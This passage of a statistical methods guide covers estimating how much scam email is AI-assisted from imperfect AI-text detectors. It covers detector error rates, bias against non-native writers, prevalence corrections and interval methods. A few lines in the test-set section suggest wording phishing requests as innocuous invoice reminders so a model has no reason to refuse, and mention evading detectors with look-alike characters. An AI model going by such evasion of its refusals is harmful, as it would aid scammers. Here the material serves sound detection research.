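An analyst can't use the control period to measure how much AI text a detector misses, because that period contains almost no AI text. The analyst has to take labelled AI text from benchmarks or generate some.

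Testing a detector on existing texts can overstate its accuracy if it was trained on similar examples. Pangram Labs trained its open model on part of a data set called EditLens, and the model then scored almost perfectly on the part held back for testing. Visokay and colleagues found that the model's sensitivity to fully generated English text was 0.899 with those results included and 0.725 without them. If the detector made no false positives, a flag rate of 10% would mean a true share of 11% at the higher sensitivity and 14% at the lower one. Analysts may be unable to check for such overlap when a commercial detector's training data are secret, which is a good reason to produce new test texts.

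Sensitivity varied widely even across the English sources without overlap. The open model's sensitivity to any AI involvement ranged from 0.660 to 1.000, and that of Binoculars from 0.363 to 0.727. On non-English text the open model's sensitivity was only 0.363. Pangram 4 reached 0.708 on the same texts, so the open model missed many that Pangram 4 found. The non-English figure is only a rough guide to any one language. The benchmark had no French, Spanish, Dutch or Japanese, and its AI texts came from models of around 2023.

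How people use a language model matters at least as much. On RAID's fully generated English text, the two detectors had nearly equal sensitivities, 0.720 for the open model and 0.727 for Binoculars. On texts that people and models wrote together, the open model flagged 94.2% and Binoculars only 34.1%. An analyst who had tested them only on RAID would have concluded that they perform about equally well.

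Those co-written texts came from AITDNA, a data set built by Dycke and colleagues. They gave 99 writers a text editor that let them ask a model to continue or revise a passage, then accept or reject the result. Each co-written text used one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, assigned at random. The editor logged every prompt and edit, so the origin of each word is known. Earlier benchmarks were mostly made by having a model polish a human text or by inserting AI passages into one, so they miss this back and forth between writer and model.

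Detailed records of how texts were written let an analyst apply different definitions of AI use to the same texts. In half of the co-written texts, models had produced at least 77% of the tokens. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the texts that were more than three-quarters AI-written. Pangram's detectors flagged at least a quarter of the texts that were less than a quarter AI-written. Those Pangram flags are correct if any AI revision counts as AI use, but false positives if only substantial AI writing counts.

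The results on light editing in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* have the same ambiguity. After a model lightly edited scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015, Pangram flagged 64% of the edited versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. The paper treats these rates as a risk of false positives because people wrote the originals. In a study that counts AI-revised text as AI-assisted, they would instead be the detectors' sensitivities.

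A test set for abuse could start with several hundred human-written scams from the control period, chosen to match the lengths, languages and types of scam in the study. The analyst would then have several current models lightly correct each one, completely rewrite it, and write a new version from a short brief. If the definition includes translation, some originals should be in other languages. Each AI text then has a human counterpart with the same subject and a similar length, so a difference in flag rates is less likely to reflect a difference in topic. The 23,100 email variants that Toth and colleagues produced are a partial template for this.

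The test set should include text from models that scammers can use now. *Synthetic Sources?* generated new texts with three recent models because the models in RAID were older and their text was possibly easier to detect. Pangram and GPTZero caught all of the new texts. This suggests that they work well on unedited text from newer models, but it doesn't show how well they would detect edited scams. The test set should also include text from open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers, because scammers can use them without a company's safeguards.

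The analyst should vary the prompts as much as the models. A request to "write a phishing email" is probably less realistic than a request for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, which gives a model no obvious reason to refuse. Other prompts should supply old scams as examples, ask for deliberate mistakes or request a particular tone.

Some of the AI texts should be altered after they are generated, as scammers would alter them. Spammers have long used misspellings and look-alike characters to get past filters. On RAID, Li and colleagues found that Binoculars caught 80.0% of unaltered AI texts, 78.4% of those with misspellings and only 37.6% of those with look-alike characters. A simpler detector based on average word probabilities caught more AI texts when they contained look-alike characters, 91.4% compared with 61.3%. It might also flag human emails that use this trick, so the control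 sample should include some.

Mixing in human writing can lower the detection rate just as much. In the nine-combination experiment, Binoculars caught 92.0% of passages of about 220 tokens written entirely by a model, but 58.8% after the researchers replaced randomly chosen portions, about 20% of each text, with human writing.

The analyst should report sensitivity separately for each kind of AI use, because nobody knows how common each kind is among scammers. Suppose a detector catches 95% of fully generated emails and 40% of lightly edited ones. If 70% of AI-assisted scam emails are fully generated and the rest are lightly edited, the detector's overall sensitivity is 78.5%. If only 30% are fully generated, its sensitivity falls to 56.5%. A larger test set would make the 95% and 40% estimates more precise, but it wouldn't show how common each kind of use is among scammers.

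Scammers sometimes forget to delete a chatbot's opening remarks from an email. Emails with clear chatbot remarks are real cases of AI-assisted abuse, so an analyst can estimate the detector's sensitivity by removing the remarks and measuring what share of the emails it still flags. But scammers who leave the remarks in probably edit little else, so this estimate is likely to be higher than the detector's sensitivity for AI-assisted scams in general.

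### Short messages, templates and non-native writers

Radvand and colleagues prove that, for their tests of whether a particular model wrote a text, both kinds of error shrink exponentially as the text gets longer. Practical detectors don't always improve with length. In the web study, Binoculars made fewer false positives on longer pages, but Pangram's open model made the most on the longest ones. All of that study's benchmark texts were longer than 500 characters, so it has no error rates for shorter texts. The open model also needs at least 50 words. An analyst studying scam text messages would have to measure both error rates from scratch and might find that no threshold works.

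Formulaic writing can look machine-made. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes research in which detectors were particularly likely to flag the literature reviews in academic papers, presumably because of their formal, standardised style. Scams that imitate bank notices or delivery alerts deliberately copy a standard style, so ordinary personal emails from the control period would be a poor control sample for them. Real bank notices would also be a poor control sample if the scams imitate them badly.

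The best-known bias is against people writing in a second language. In 2023 Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. As *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays but almost none of those by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that every detector flagged had unusually low perplexity. The detectors flagged fewer TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their vocabulary, and more of the American essays after their vocabulary was simplified. This suggests that the detectors were reacting to simple, predictable wording, whether or not AI had produced it.

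Later tests show that the bias depends on the detector and the length of the text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found no evidence that GPTZero made more false positives on essays of 250 to 500 words when the applicants were international or had taken an English test. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the plagiarism-detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words. Many scam emails are shorter than that. However, Geng and Poibeau cite a 2025 study in which every detector tested was highly sensitive to the writer's level of English.

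Park and colleagues compared manuscripts written before ChatGPT with professionally edited versions, so the writers and content stayed the same. Editing reduced the false-positive rate of the MAGE detector from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised that of Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%. The rate for Binoculars stayed close to zero. More fluent English can therefore make a false positive more or less likely, depending on the detector. The study had no native writers for comparison, and half of its manuscripts were longer than 950 words, so it can't show how large the gap between native and non-native writers would be in short emails.

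Researchers have studied other groups less. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal evidence that detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI, but notes that research has not established a link between autistic writing and predictable wording, as it has for non-native writing.

These differences can create false patterns in a study of abuse. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of scams by non-native writers and 2% of those by native writers, the study will show an eight-point difference between the groups even if neither uses AI. The control period can rule this out. In the 2025 admissions cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69.3% of international applicants and 38.6% of domestic ones. The earlier essays showed no such gap, so a higher false-positive rate for international applicants probably does not explain it. GPTZero could still miss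 AI text more often in one group than in the other, since the control essays cannot be used to measure how much AI text it misses.

### Calibrated scores and error rates

If a detector's score is calibrated as a probability, about 90% of the texts scored 0.9 are AI-assisted. An analyst can check this by grouping labelled texts by score and counting how many in each group are AI-assisted, but the result depends on the share of AI-assisted texts in the labelled set. The false-positive rate and sensitivity don't depend on that share, because the false-positive rate is measured only on human texts and sensitivity only on AI-assisted ones.

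Suppose a company calibrates its detector on a set that is half human and half AI-assisted. For a score s, the odds that a text is AI-assisted are s/(1 − s) in that set. If an analyst then uses the detector where the prevalence is p, and each kind of text still looks the same, the odds become

s/(1 − s) × p/(1 − p)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a scam in the company's set is AI-assisted. Where only 2% of scams are AI-assisted, the odds are 9 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.18 to 1, so about 16% of the scams with that score are AI-assisted.

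| Score calibrated at 50% prevalence | AI-assisted share of texts with that score at 10% prevalence | At 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 67% |

Recalibrating the score for the new setting requires knowing the prevalence, which is what the analyst is trying to estimate. The analyst can avoid this problem by flagging every email that scores above a threshold. If a threshold of 0.9 correctly flags 80% of AI-assisted emails and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones, those rates will hold at any prevalence, provided each kind of email stays the same.

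Some products give labels as well as scores. GPTZero estimates probabilities for "AI written", "human" and "mixed", assigns the most probable label and adds a confidence level. The admissions study counted an essay as AI-written only if it received that label with high confidence. An analyst can treat such a rule as a threshold and measure how often control-period texts and AI test texts meet it, regardless of what the underlying numbers mean.

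## Correcting the flag rate and putting an interval on it

An analyst who has measured a detector's sensitivity and false-positive rate can convert its flag rate into an estimate of the true share with a few lines of algebra. Calculating the interval around that estimate takes more care, and the interval is often much wider than you would expect from the size of the email sample.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

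The correction starts from the equation given earlier, in which the flag rate is prevalence × sensitivity plus (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate. Collecting the terms that contain the prevalence gives

flag rate = false-positive rate + prevalence × (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

With no AI text at all, the flag rate equals the false-positive rate. Each percentage point of AI text then raises it by the gap between the two error rates, which is 0.75 points for the detector in the scam email example. Solving for the prevalence gives

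prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the 10,000 scam emails, the corrected share is (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%, which is the true share.

Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the 1978 paper *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, but *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018) traces it to work by Gart and Buck in 1966. Machine-learning researchers later arrived at the same formula, which they call "adjusted count" or "adjusted classify and count". *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) credits Vucetic and Obradovic with first describing it as a quantification method in 2001. Forman derived it again in 2005.

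The method also works for detectors with more than two labels. If a detector sorts texts into human-written, AI-edited and fully generated, the analyst measures how often each kind of text receives each label. That gives one equation for each label, and solving them together gives the share of each kind of text.

Some studies correct only for false positives. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), which estimates how many scientific papers language models wrote, takes its false-positive rate from 2020–2022 papers and assumes the detector misses nothing. The denominator is therefore one minus the false-positive rate. In the email example, this gives 0.015 / 0.95, or 1.6%. If the detector's sensitivity were 40%, the correct estimate would be 4.3%. An estimate that ignores misses is therefore a lower limit, provided the false-positive rate is right.

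Many researchers make no correction. *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates* (2025) reviewed 314 coronavirus antibody surveys and found that about three quarters had not corrected for test errors. Of the 122 uncorrected surveys that reported both error rates, 60% probably came within one percentage point of the right answer. The others could be as much as 12 points too low or 7 points too high. But the antibody tests had a median specificity of 99.6%, and few detectors of AI text can match that on unfamiliar material.

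### Where the uncertainty comes from

The corrected estimate depends on the flag rate, the false-positive rate and the sensitivity, and each has its own sampling error. Suppose the detector flagged 50 of the 1,000 human-written scams used to measure the false-positive rate, and 200 of the 250 AI-assisted scams used to measure sensitivity.

The delta method, a standard approximation, works out how far the estimate moves when each measurement changes slightly. Write a for the flag rate, f for the false-positive rate, s for the sensitivity and p for the corrected prevalence. A small increase in a raises p by 1/(s − f) times as much. The same increase in f lowers p by (1 − p)/(s − f) times as much, and in s by p/(s − f) times as much. If the three samples are independent, their contributions to the variance add up:

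variance of p = [ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/r + p² s(1 − s)/m ] / (s − f)²

where n is the number of emails, r the number of human test texts and m the number of AI test texts. Edwards and colleagues give the same formula, written with specificity in place of the false-positive rate.

| Measurement | Texts | Its standard error | Change in the estimate per point | Contribution to the standard error | Share of the variance |
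|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, 6.5% | 10,000 | 0.25 points | +1.33 points | 0.33 points | 12% |
| False-positive rate, 5% | 1,000 | 0.69 points | −1.31 points | 0.90 points | 88% |
| Sensitivity, 80% | 250 | 2.53 points | −0.03 points | 0.07 points | 0.5% |

The squares of the contributions add, so the overall standard error is √(0.33² + 0.90² + 0.07²), or about 0.96 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 2%, from 0.1% to 3.9%. After scoring 10,000 emails, the analyst can't tell whether AI's share is negligible or nearly 4%.

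Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the human test texts, so collecting more of them helps most.

| Data | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Original samples | 0.1% to 3.9% |
| Ten times as many emails (100,000) | 0.2% to 3.8% |
| Ten times as many AI test texts (2,500) | 0.1% to 3.9% |
| Ten times as many human test texts (10,000) | 1.1% to 2.9% |

Adding 9,000 human texts shrinks the interval by more than half, while adding 90,000 emails shrinks it by about 5%. A similar limit applies to any method that learns from labelled examples in this way. Vaz and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of such methods falls only as fast as the smaller of the labelled and unlabelled samples allows.

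Sensitivity matters more when AI text is common. If half the emails were AI-assisted, the standard error would be 1.9 points, and over 80% of the variance would come from uncertainty in the sensitivity. The two error rates contribute equally to the variance at a prevalence of about 21%. An analyst should therefore spend the labelling budget on human texts if they expect a low share of AI use and on AI texts if they expect a high one.

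At 2% prevalence, uncertainty in the sensitivity adds very little to the interval, but that small addition covers only chance variation in the test set, not differences between the test set and real scams. If the true sensitivity were 56.5%, as in the earlier example where most scammers only edit lightly, the estimate should be 2.9%.

An estimate of the change in AI's share can be more precise than an estimate of the share itself. Suppose a detector flags 6.5% of 10,000 emails one month and 8.0% of 10,000 the next, so the corrected share rises from 2% to 4%. The analyst subtracts the same false-positive rate from both months' flag rates, so an error in that rate cancels out of the numerator of the difference. The 95% interval for the increase is about 1.0 to 3.0 percentage points. If the detector's error rates were the same in both months, the analyst can be confident that AI's share rose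 while knowing little about its starting level.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Analysts often take the shortcut of treating the error rates as exact. In the email example, the interval would then reflect only the uncertainty in the flag rate and would run from 1.4% to 2.6%. If analysts repeated the whole study many times with fresh samples, only about half of the intervals computed this way would contain the true share. This proportion is called the coverage, and it should be 95% for a 95% interval.

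An even worse shortcut is to treat the corrected figure of 2% as if someone had examined 10,000 emails and found exactly 200 to be AI-assisted. The resulting interval is 1.7% to 2.3%. It leaves out the division by 0.75 and the extra noise from false positives, so its coverage would be about 60% even if the error rates were known exactly. With error rates measured on the samples above, coverage falls to about 22%.

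Hársfalvi and Reiczigel (2023), in *Profil-likelihood konfidenciaintervallum alkalmazása betegség prevalenciájára, ha a diagnosztikai teszt hibával terhelt*, recount that in 2010 statisticians worked out an exact interval for use when the error rates are known. In 2014, Lang and Reiczigel pointed out that treating estimated error rates as known still makes the interval too short, especially when the validation samples are small.

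Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, compared the available methods by simulation. They drew 1,000 combinations of prevalence, error rates and sample sizes, simulated 1,000 studies for each, and measured the share of each method's 95% intervals that contained the true prevalence. That share was well below 95% for four traditional methods. Three of them treat the error rates as known, and the fourth, Rogan and Gladen's, allows for uncertainty in both rates but relies on a normal approximation. The share was close to 95% for the interval proposed by Lang and Reiczigel and for a Bayesian interval.

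The normal approximation fails most obviously when the detector flags none of the human test texts. The measured false-positive rate is then zero, so f(1 − f) is zero and the delta method treats the rate as perfectly known. The documentation for the R function *prevSeSp*, which calculates the Lang-Reiczigel interval, gives an example. A test was positive for 51 of 2,971 subjects and had produced no false positives in a validation sample of only 20. The delta method gives an interval of 1.3% to 2.3%, while the Lang-Reiczigel interval runs from 0 to 5.3% because false positives could plausibly account for every positive result.

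Lang and Reiczigel get this result by making a small adjustment to the samples before applying a normal approximation. For a 95% interval, the adjustment is roughly the same as adding two positive and two negative results to the main sample, and one success and one failure to each validation sample. A sample of 20 human texts with no flags becomes 22 with one flag, so its error rate is no longer zero. The adjustment makes little difference for the scam emails, because the detector flagged 50 of the human test texts. The Lang-Reiczigel interval for those emails is 0 to 3.8%.

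The Bayesian version describes each unknown quantity with a probability distribution. Flor and colleagues start by treating every prevalence from 0 to 100% as equally likely. They describe the error rates with beta distributions, which only allow values between 0 and 1. In the email example, 50 flags in 1,000 human texts would give a Beta(51, 951) distribution for the false-positive rate, and 200 flags in 250 AI texts would give Beta(201, 51) for the sensitivity. A computer then draws many combinations of the three quantities, favouring those that would make 650 flags in 10,000 emails likely. The average of the prevalence draws is the estimate, and the shortest range that holds 95% of them is the interval, which can never include a negative share. If no good test set exists, the analyst can use an expert's judgement of the sensitivity, but the estimate then depends on that judgement.

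Flor and colleagues prefer the Bayesian method. Hársfalvi and Reiczigel ran more simulations on the same 1,000 combinations and found that it did slightly worse than the alternatives. Its coverage fell below 93% in 7.7% of the combinations, compared with 0.1% for Lang-Reiczigel. Hársfalvi and Reiczigel's own interval uses profile likelihood, which keeps every prevalence that fits the data acceptably well when the error rates are set to the values that suit it best. Its coverage fell below 93% in 0.3% of the combinations, and at a prevalence of 2% it was on average about 8% shorter than the Lang-Reiczigel interval. These differences are small compared with the damage from treating the error rates as exact, so an analyst could reasonably use any of the three.

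A large study can still get a narrow interval after allowing for detector errors. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate Bayesian model to estimate that about 24% of eligible webpages involved AI in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. Their control period included 1.77 million English pages, so the false-positive rate had very little sampling error.

### Impossible estimates and weak detectors

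The formula can produce a negative share. If the detector had flagged 4% of the scam emails, below its measured false-positive rate of 5%, the estimate would be −0.01 / 0.75, or −1.3%. The estimate exceeds 100% when the flag rate is higher than the measured sensitivity. Of 2,125 Swiss schoolchildren tested in June 2022, 2,008 (94.5%) tested positive on an antibody test described in *Potential for Bias in Prevalence Estimates*. The test had a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 99.2%, so the formula gives 100.5%.

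Either result may be due to chance. A flag rate of 4% is about 1.4 standard errors below the false-positive rate measured on 1,000 human texts, which could easily happen if scammers used almost no AI. A flag rate of 2% would be more than four standard errors below that rate. The most likely explanation would then be that the human test texts differ from the human-written emails in the sample, or that someone changed the detector's threshold or version.

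In Flor and colleagues' simulations, 4% of the estimates fell outside the possible range by chance, even though the error rates were correct. They warn that in real studies such a result can mean that the validation data don't fit the population, and that it may be better not to correct the estimate until the cause is clear. They cite an Australian study of a stomach infection that published only uncorrected figures. Correcting them would have given negative prevalences in two age groups.

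An observed flag rate also rules out some error rates. Edwards and colleagues point out that if 30% of results are positive and the specificity is above 70%, the sensitivity must be at least 30%. An analyst can check a vendor's claim in the same way. If a detector flags 6.5% of emails and is more likely to flag AI text than human text, its false-positive rate on those emails cannot be much above 6.5%. Analysts trying a range of error rates should drop the combinations that could not have produced the observed flag rate.

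Researchers often clip impossible estimates to 0 or 100%. Forman does this, and the prevSeSp function does it for negative values by default. Clipping always brings an impossible estimate closer to the truth, because the true share must be between 0 and 100%. But it also hides the warning and biases averages. If AI's share were zero, about half of studies like the email example would produce negative estimates, and clipping those to 0 would make the average estimate about 0.4%. The unclipped estimate belongs in the results alongside the clipped one.

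The correction fails when the sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, because the formula then divides by zero. Such a detector flags the same percentage of emails however many are AI-assisted. If the sensitivity is only slightly higher than the false-positive rate, the estimate is almost useless. With a sensitivity of 15% and the same false-positive rate of 5%, the formula divides by 0.10, and the interval for a true share of 2% would run from −12% to 16%.

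A flag rate of zero is equally uninformative if the detector misses most AI text. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a language model that checks the work of automated transaction agents. On one set of conversations the checker raised no alarms, so no correction could recover the true number of failures. The same problem arises when a detector with 20% sensitivity and no false positives flags none of 500 scam emails. By the rule of three, its true flag rate could be as high as 0.6%, so up to 3% of the emails could be AI-assisted.

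The same paper estimated that, where the checker did raise alarms, the true failure rate was three to six times the reported rate. It presents this range as a rough illustration because it measured sensitivity per type of failure but the alarm rate per turn of conversation. An analyst would make the same mistake of mixing units by using sensitivity measured on single messages to correct a share of campaigns.

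### Choosing a threshold for counting

The best threshold for estimating a share gives the narrowest interval, and it may not be the one that classifies the most texts correctly. A stricter threshold reduces noise by producing fewer false positives, but it can shrink the gap between the two error rates, which magnifies the remaining noise. The table shows four thresholds for a hypothetical detector, with the same sample sizes as before.

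| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Gap | Accuracy at 2% prevalence | Standard error at 2% prevalence | Standard error at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 12% | 0.78 | 88.0% | 1.36 points | 1.52 points |
| Original | 80% | 5% | 0.75 | 94.7% | 0.96 points | 1.87 points |
| Strict | 60% | 1% | 0.59 | 98.2% | 0.59 points | 2.75 points |
| Very strict | 20% | 0.1% | 0.20 | 98.3% | 0.66 points | 6.54 points |

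If 2% of emails are AI-assisted, the strict threshold gives the most precise estimate of that share, even though it misses 40% of AI text. The very strict threshold classifies emails slightly more accurately but gives a less precise estimate. If half the emails are AI-assisted, the loose threshold gives the most precise estimate.

*Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (Kloos, Karch and colleagues, 2023) describes several simple rules for choosing a threshold. One, MAX, picks the threshold with the largest gap between sensitivity and false-positive rate. This protects against a denominator near zero, but in the table it would pick the loose threshold, whose standard error at 2% prevalence is more than twice that of the strict one. Another rule picks the threshold where sensitivity is 50%. A third, Median Sweep, instead applies the correction at every threshold where the gap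 exceeds one quarter and takes the median of the results.

Patrone and Kearsley (2022), in *Minimizing Uncertainty in Prevalence Estimates*, look for the most precise choice directly. They work with antibody tests, and observe that estimating a prevalence doesn't require a diagnosis for each person. Any range of test results will do if it is more common among infected people than among uninfected ones, or the reverse. They choose the range that minimises

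a(1 − a) / (s − f)²

where a is the fraction of all results that fall in the range, and s and f are the fractions for infected and uninfected people. This is the flag rate's part of the variance formula, since Patrone and Kearsley assume that s and f are known exactly. An analyst with small test sets should minimise the full variance instead. In the table, both versions favour the strict threshold at 2% prevalence.

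The best threshold depends on the prevalence, which the analyst doesn't yet know. Patrone and Kearsley suggest starting with a guess, estimating the prevalence, and using the result to update the threshold. For scam email, an analyst could do this on a small pilot sample and then fix the threshold before scoring the main sample. Choosing among thresholds after seeing the estimate each one gives would make it too easy to pick a convenient answer.

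Very strict thresholds also require large control samples. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the analyst would expect only one flag in 1,000 human texts and might well see none. With so few flags, the standard error in the table is unreliable, and the analyst needs one of the better intervals.

### Templates and campaigns

All the formulas so far assume that each text is an independent draw, but scam emails often come in many copies or close variants from one campaign.

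If the 1,000 human test emails are ten copies each of 100 templates, they amount to only 100 independent texts. The standard error of the corrected share then rises from 0.96 to 2.9 percentage points, and the interval widens to between −3.6% and 7.6%.

The usual way to get an interval when observations come in related groups is a cluster bootstrap, which simulates repeating the study by drawing whole groups at random from the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used one to estimate how often pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, from an imperfect classifier's labels. Comments on the same paper are related, so each of the 10,000 rounds drew 82 papers at random from the 82 in the study, allowing repeats, and pooled their pairs to get a new flag rate. Each round also drew a new sensitivity and specificity to reflect the size of the validation samples,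 then applied the Rogan-Gladen formula. The spread of the 10,000 results gave the interval.

For scam emails, each round would have these steps:

1. Draw as many campaigns as the sample contains, allowing repeats, and calculate the flag rate for all their messages, with any sampling weights.
2. Draw templates from the control period in the same way and calculate the false-positive rate.
3. Draw from the AI test set, keeping together all the texts made from one original scam, and calculate the sensitivity.
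4. Apply the correction to the three new rates.

After 10,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* drew its new error rates as if every validation example were independent. That would understate the uncertainty for scams built from shared templates, so the second and third steps draw whole groups.

Large campaigns can make the interval very wide. In the invented month described earlier, one campaign of 4,000 AI-written messages accounted for 40% of all messages, and 99 human campaigns sent the rest. Even with a perfect detector, a random draw of 100 campaigns with replacement leaves out the AI-assisted one about 37% of the time, and sometimes includes it two or three times. If the human campaigns are all the same size, the resulting interval runs from 0 to 67%. Treating the 10,000 messages as independent would give an interval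 of 39% to 41%.

The wide interval reflects how much AI's share could have varied if a different set of similar campaigns had been active. If the analyst only wants the share for that month and has scored every message, the choice of campaigns adds no uncertainty, although the detector's errors still do. When one campaign dominates, giving the estimate with and without it is more informative than relying on the bootstrap alone.

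The bootstrap also fails when the detector flags none of the control templates, because every redraw then gives a false-positive rate of zero. The analyst can instead apply the Lang-Reiczigel or Bayesian method to the number of distinct templates.

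## Estimating the share from scores or word frequencies

The Rogan-Gladen correction treats an email that barely passes the threshold the same as one with the highest possible score. Other estimators use the scores directly, and one uses word counts instead of a detector. These methods can give a more precise estimate from the same emails. Most of them still rely on the same assumption as the Rogan-Gladen correction, called label shift. Under this assumption, AI's share can differ between the test texts and the sample, but human-written and AI-assisted emails must each look the same in both.

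The easiest way to use scores is to replace the flag rate with the average score. Suppose a detector's average score is 0.12 on human-written scams from the control period and 0.82 on AI-assisted test scams. If the average across the sample is 0.134, AI's share is (0.134 − 0.12) / (0.82 − 0.12), or 2%. Vaz and colleagues call this the ratio estimator, and the simple correction is the special case in which every score is 0 or 1. The scores don't have to be probabilities, and the emails' topics can change as long as human-written and AI-assisted emails each keep the same distribution of scores.

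### Expectation-maximisation on calibrated scores

Expectation-maximisation (EM) needs calibrated scores. Adjusting those scores to a new sample requires knowing the share, which is what the analyst is trying to find. EM therefore starts with a guess at the share, adjusts the scores to fit it, and takes their average as the next guess. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker set out this use of EM in 2002.

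Let t be AI's share of the calibration set, p the current guess and s an email's score. The adjusted probability that the email is AI-assisted is

(p/t)·s / [ (p/t)·s + ((1 − p)/(1 − t))·(1 − s) ]

The analyst starts with p equal to t, adjusts every score, averages the results to get a new p, and repeats until p stops changing. The table shows this calculation for four emails with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, from a detector calibrated on a set that was half AI-assisted.

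| Current guess | Score 0.9 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.2 | Score 0.1 | Average (next guess) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 0.42 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Final: 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.38 |

The plain average of the scores, 0.45, is too close to 50% because the scores assume that half of all emails are AI-assisted. Each round removes part of that assumption. (Four emails are far too few for a real estimate, and the standard error here is about 38 percentage points.)

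The final figure is the maximum likelihood estimate, the share that makes the observed scores most probable. *Minimising quantifier variance under prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2021) shows that the likelihood has only one peak unless every email is equally probable under both kinds of writing, so EM cannot stop at a lower peak. The estimate can be 0 or 100% but never outside that range. This avoids negative shares but, like clipping, hides the warning that a negative share would give.

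*Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) examines whether three estimators would recover the true share from unlimited data under label shift. EM and the simple correction would, but CDE-Iterate, another iterative method, can converge to the wrong share.

EM's main weakness is that it depends on calibration. If the detector's calibration set had been 20% AI-assisted instead of 50%, the same four scores would give an estimate of 100%, because a score of 0.2 would then be neutral and 0.6 would be strong evidence of AI. An analyst using a commercial detector may not know t, or whether the scores are calibrated at all. Recalibrating the scores on control-period emails and AI test emails is safer, because the analyst knows the share there.

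### How much precision the scores add

Tasche calculated the standard errors of two score-based estimators for a simple model in which human and AI scores follow two overlapping bell curves. The sample has 100 texts, 20% of them AI-assisted, and the analyst knows both curves exactly. The table adds the standard error of the simple correction at its best threshold, calculated for the same model.

| Chance that a random AI text outscores a random human one | Simple correction | Average score | Maximum likelihood |
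|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 12.3 points | 10.8 points | 10.2 points |
| 92% | 6.3 points | 6.4 points | 5.7 points |
| 98% | 4.7 points | 5.2 points | 4.6 points |

With the weakest detector, an analyst using the simple correction would need about 45% more texts to match the precision of maximum likelihood, but with the strongest, the two methods are almost equally precise. Improving the detector helps much more than improving the formula, which is how Tasche responds to the suggestion that a mediocre classifier is good enough for counting. Perfect labels would give a standard error of 4.0 points.

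These gains reduce only the variance from the sample of emails. In the scam email example, 88% of the variance came from the human test texts, which EM still needs to calibrate the scores, so EM would narrow that interval very little.

Moreo, González and del Coz (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Quantification via Compositional Data Analysis*, compared six estimators on 42 collections of text, images and tabular data, ranking them from 1 (best) to 6 on each collection. The average rank was 2.5 for EM, 4.1 for the simple correction, 4.6 for plain counting and 5.7, the worst, for averaging the scores without correction. However, the researchers built every test sample to satisfy label shift, so the ranking doesn't show which method works best when scammers change models.

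EM did less well on intervals. The coverage of nominal 95% intervals differed from 95% by an average of 10.9 percentage points for a Bayesian version of EM and 4.4 points for a Bayesian version of the simple correction, whose intervals were wider. Intervals made by resampling the uncorrected counts were off by an average of 39 points. An analyst who prefers EM's estimate should test its intervals on samples with known shares before relying on them.

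### Separating edited from generated text

The simple correction also works for a detector with separate labels for human-written, AI-edited and fully generated emails. Suppose tests on known texts show how often the detector uses each label:

| True kind | Labelled human | Labelled edited | Labelled generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 94% | 5% | 1% |
| AI-edited | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Fully generated | 5% | 15% | 80% |

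This is a confusion matrix. In a sample of 10,000 emails, the detector labels 7,855 human, 1,425 edited and 720 generated. Let h, e and g be the true shares. Then

0.05h + 0.40e + 0.15g = 0.1425

0.01h + 0.10e + 0.80g = 0.0720

h + e + g = 1

The solution is h = 70%, e = 25% and g = 5%. The raw labels put edited emails at 14%, which is far too low, and generated emails at 7%, which is too high.

Solving these equations amounts to inverting the confusion matrix. Lipton, Wang and Smola presented the method in 2018 as a way to correct "black box" predictors, because it uses only a classifier's outputs. Moreo and colleagues point out that the method is equivalent to adjusted count. Vaz and colleagues extend it to work with average scores. When chance produces a negative share, they replace the solution with the nearest set of nonnegative shares that add up to 100%.

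The estimates become unreliable when the detector labels two kinds of text in similar proportions. Here, an error of one percentage point in the share labelled edited moves the estimated share of edited emails by about three points. The method fails completely if the detector labels edited emails in the same proportions as some mix of the other two kinds. Suppose it labelled 49.5% of edited emails human, 10% edited and 40.5% generated, which is halfway between its results for human-written and fully generated emails. Replacing 1,000 edited emails in a sample with 500 human-written and 500 fully generated ones would then, on average, leave the number of emails with each label unchanged.

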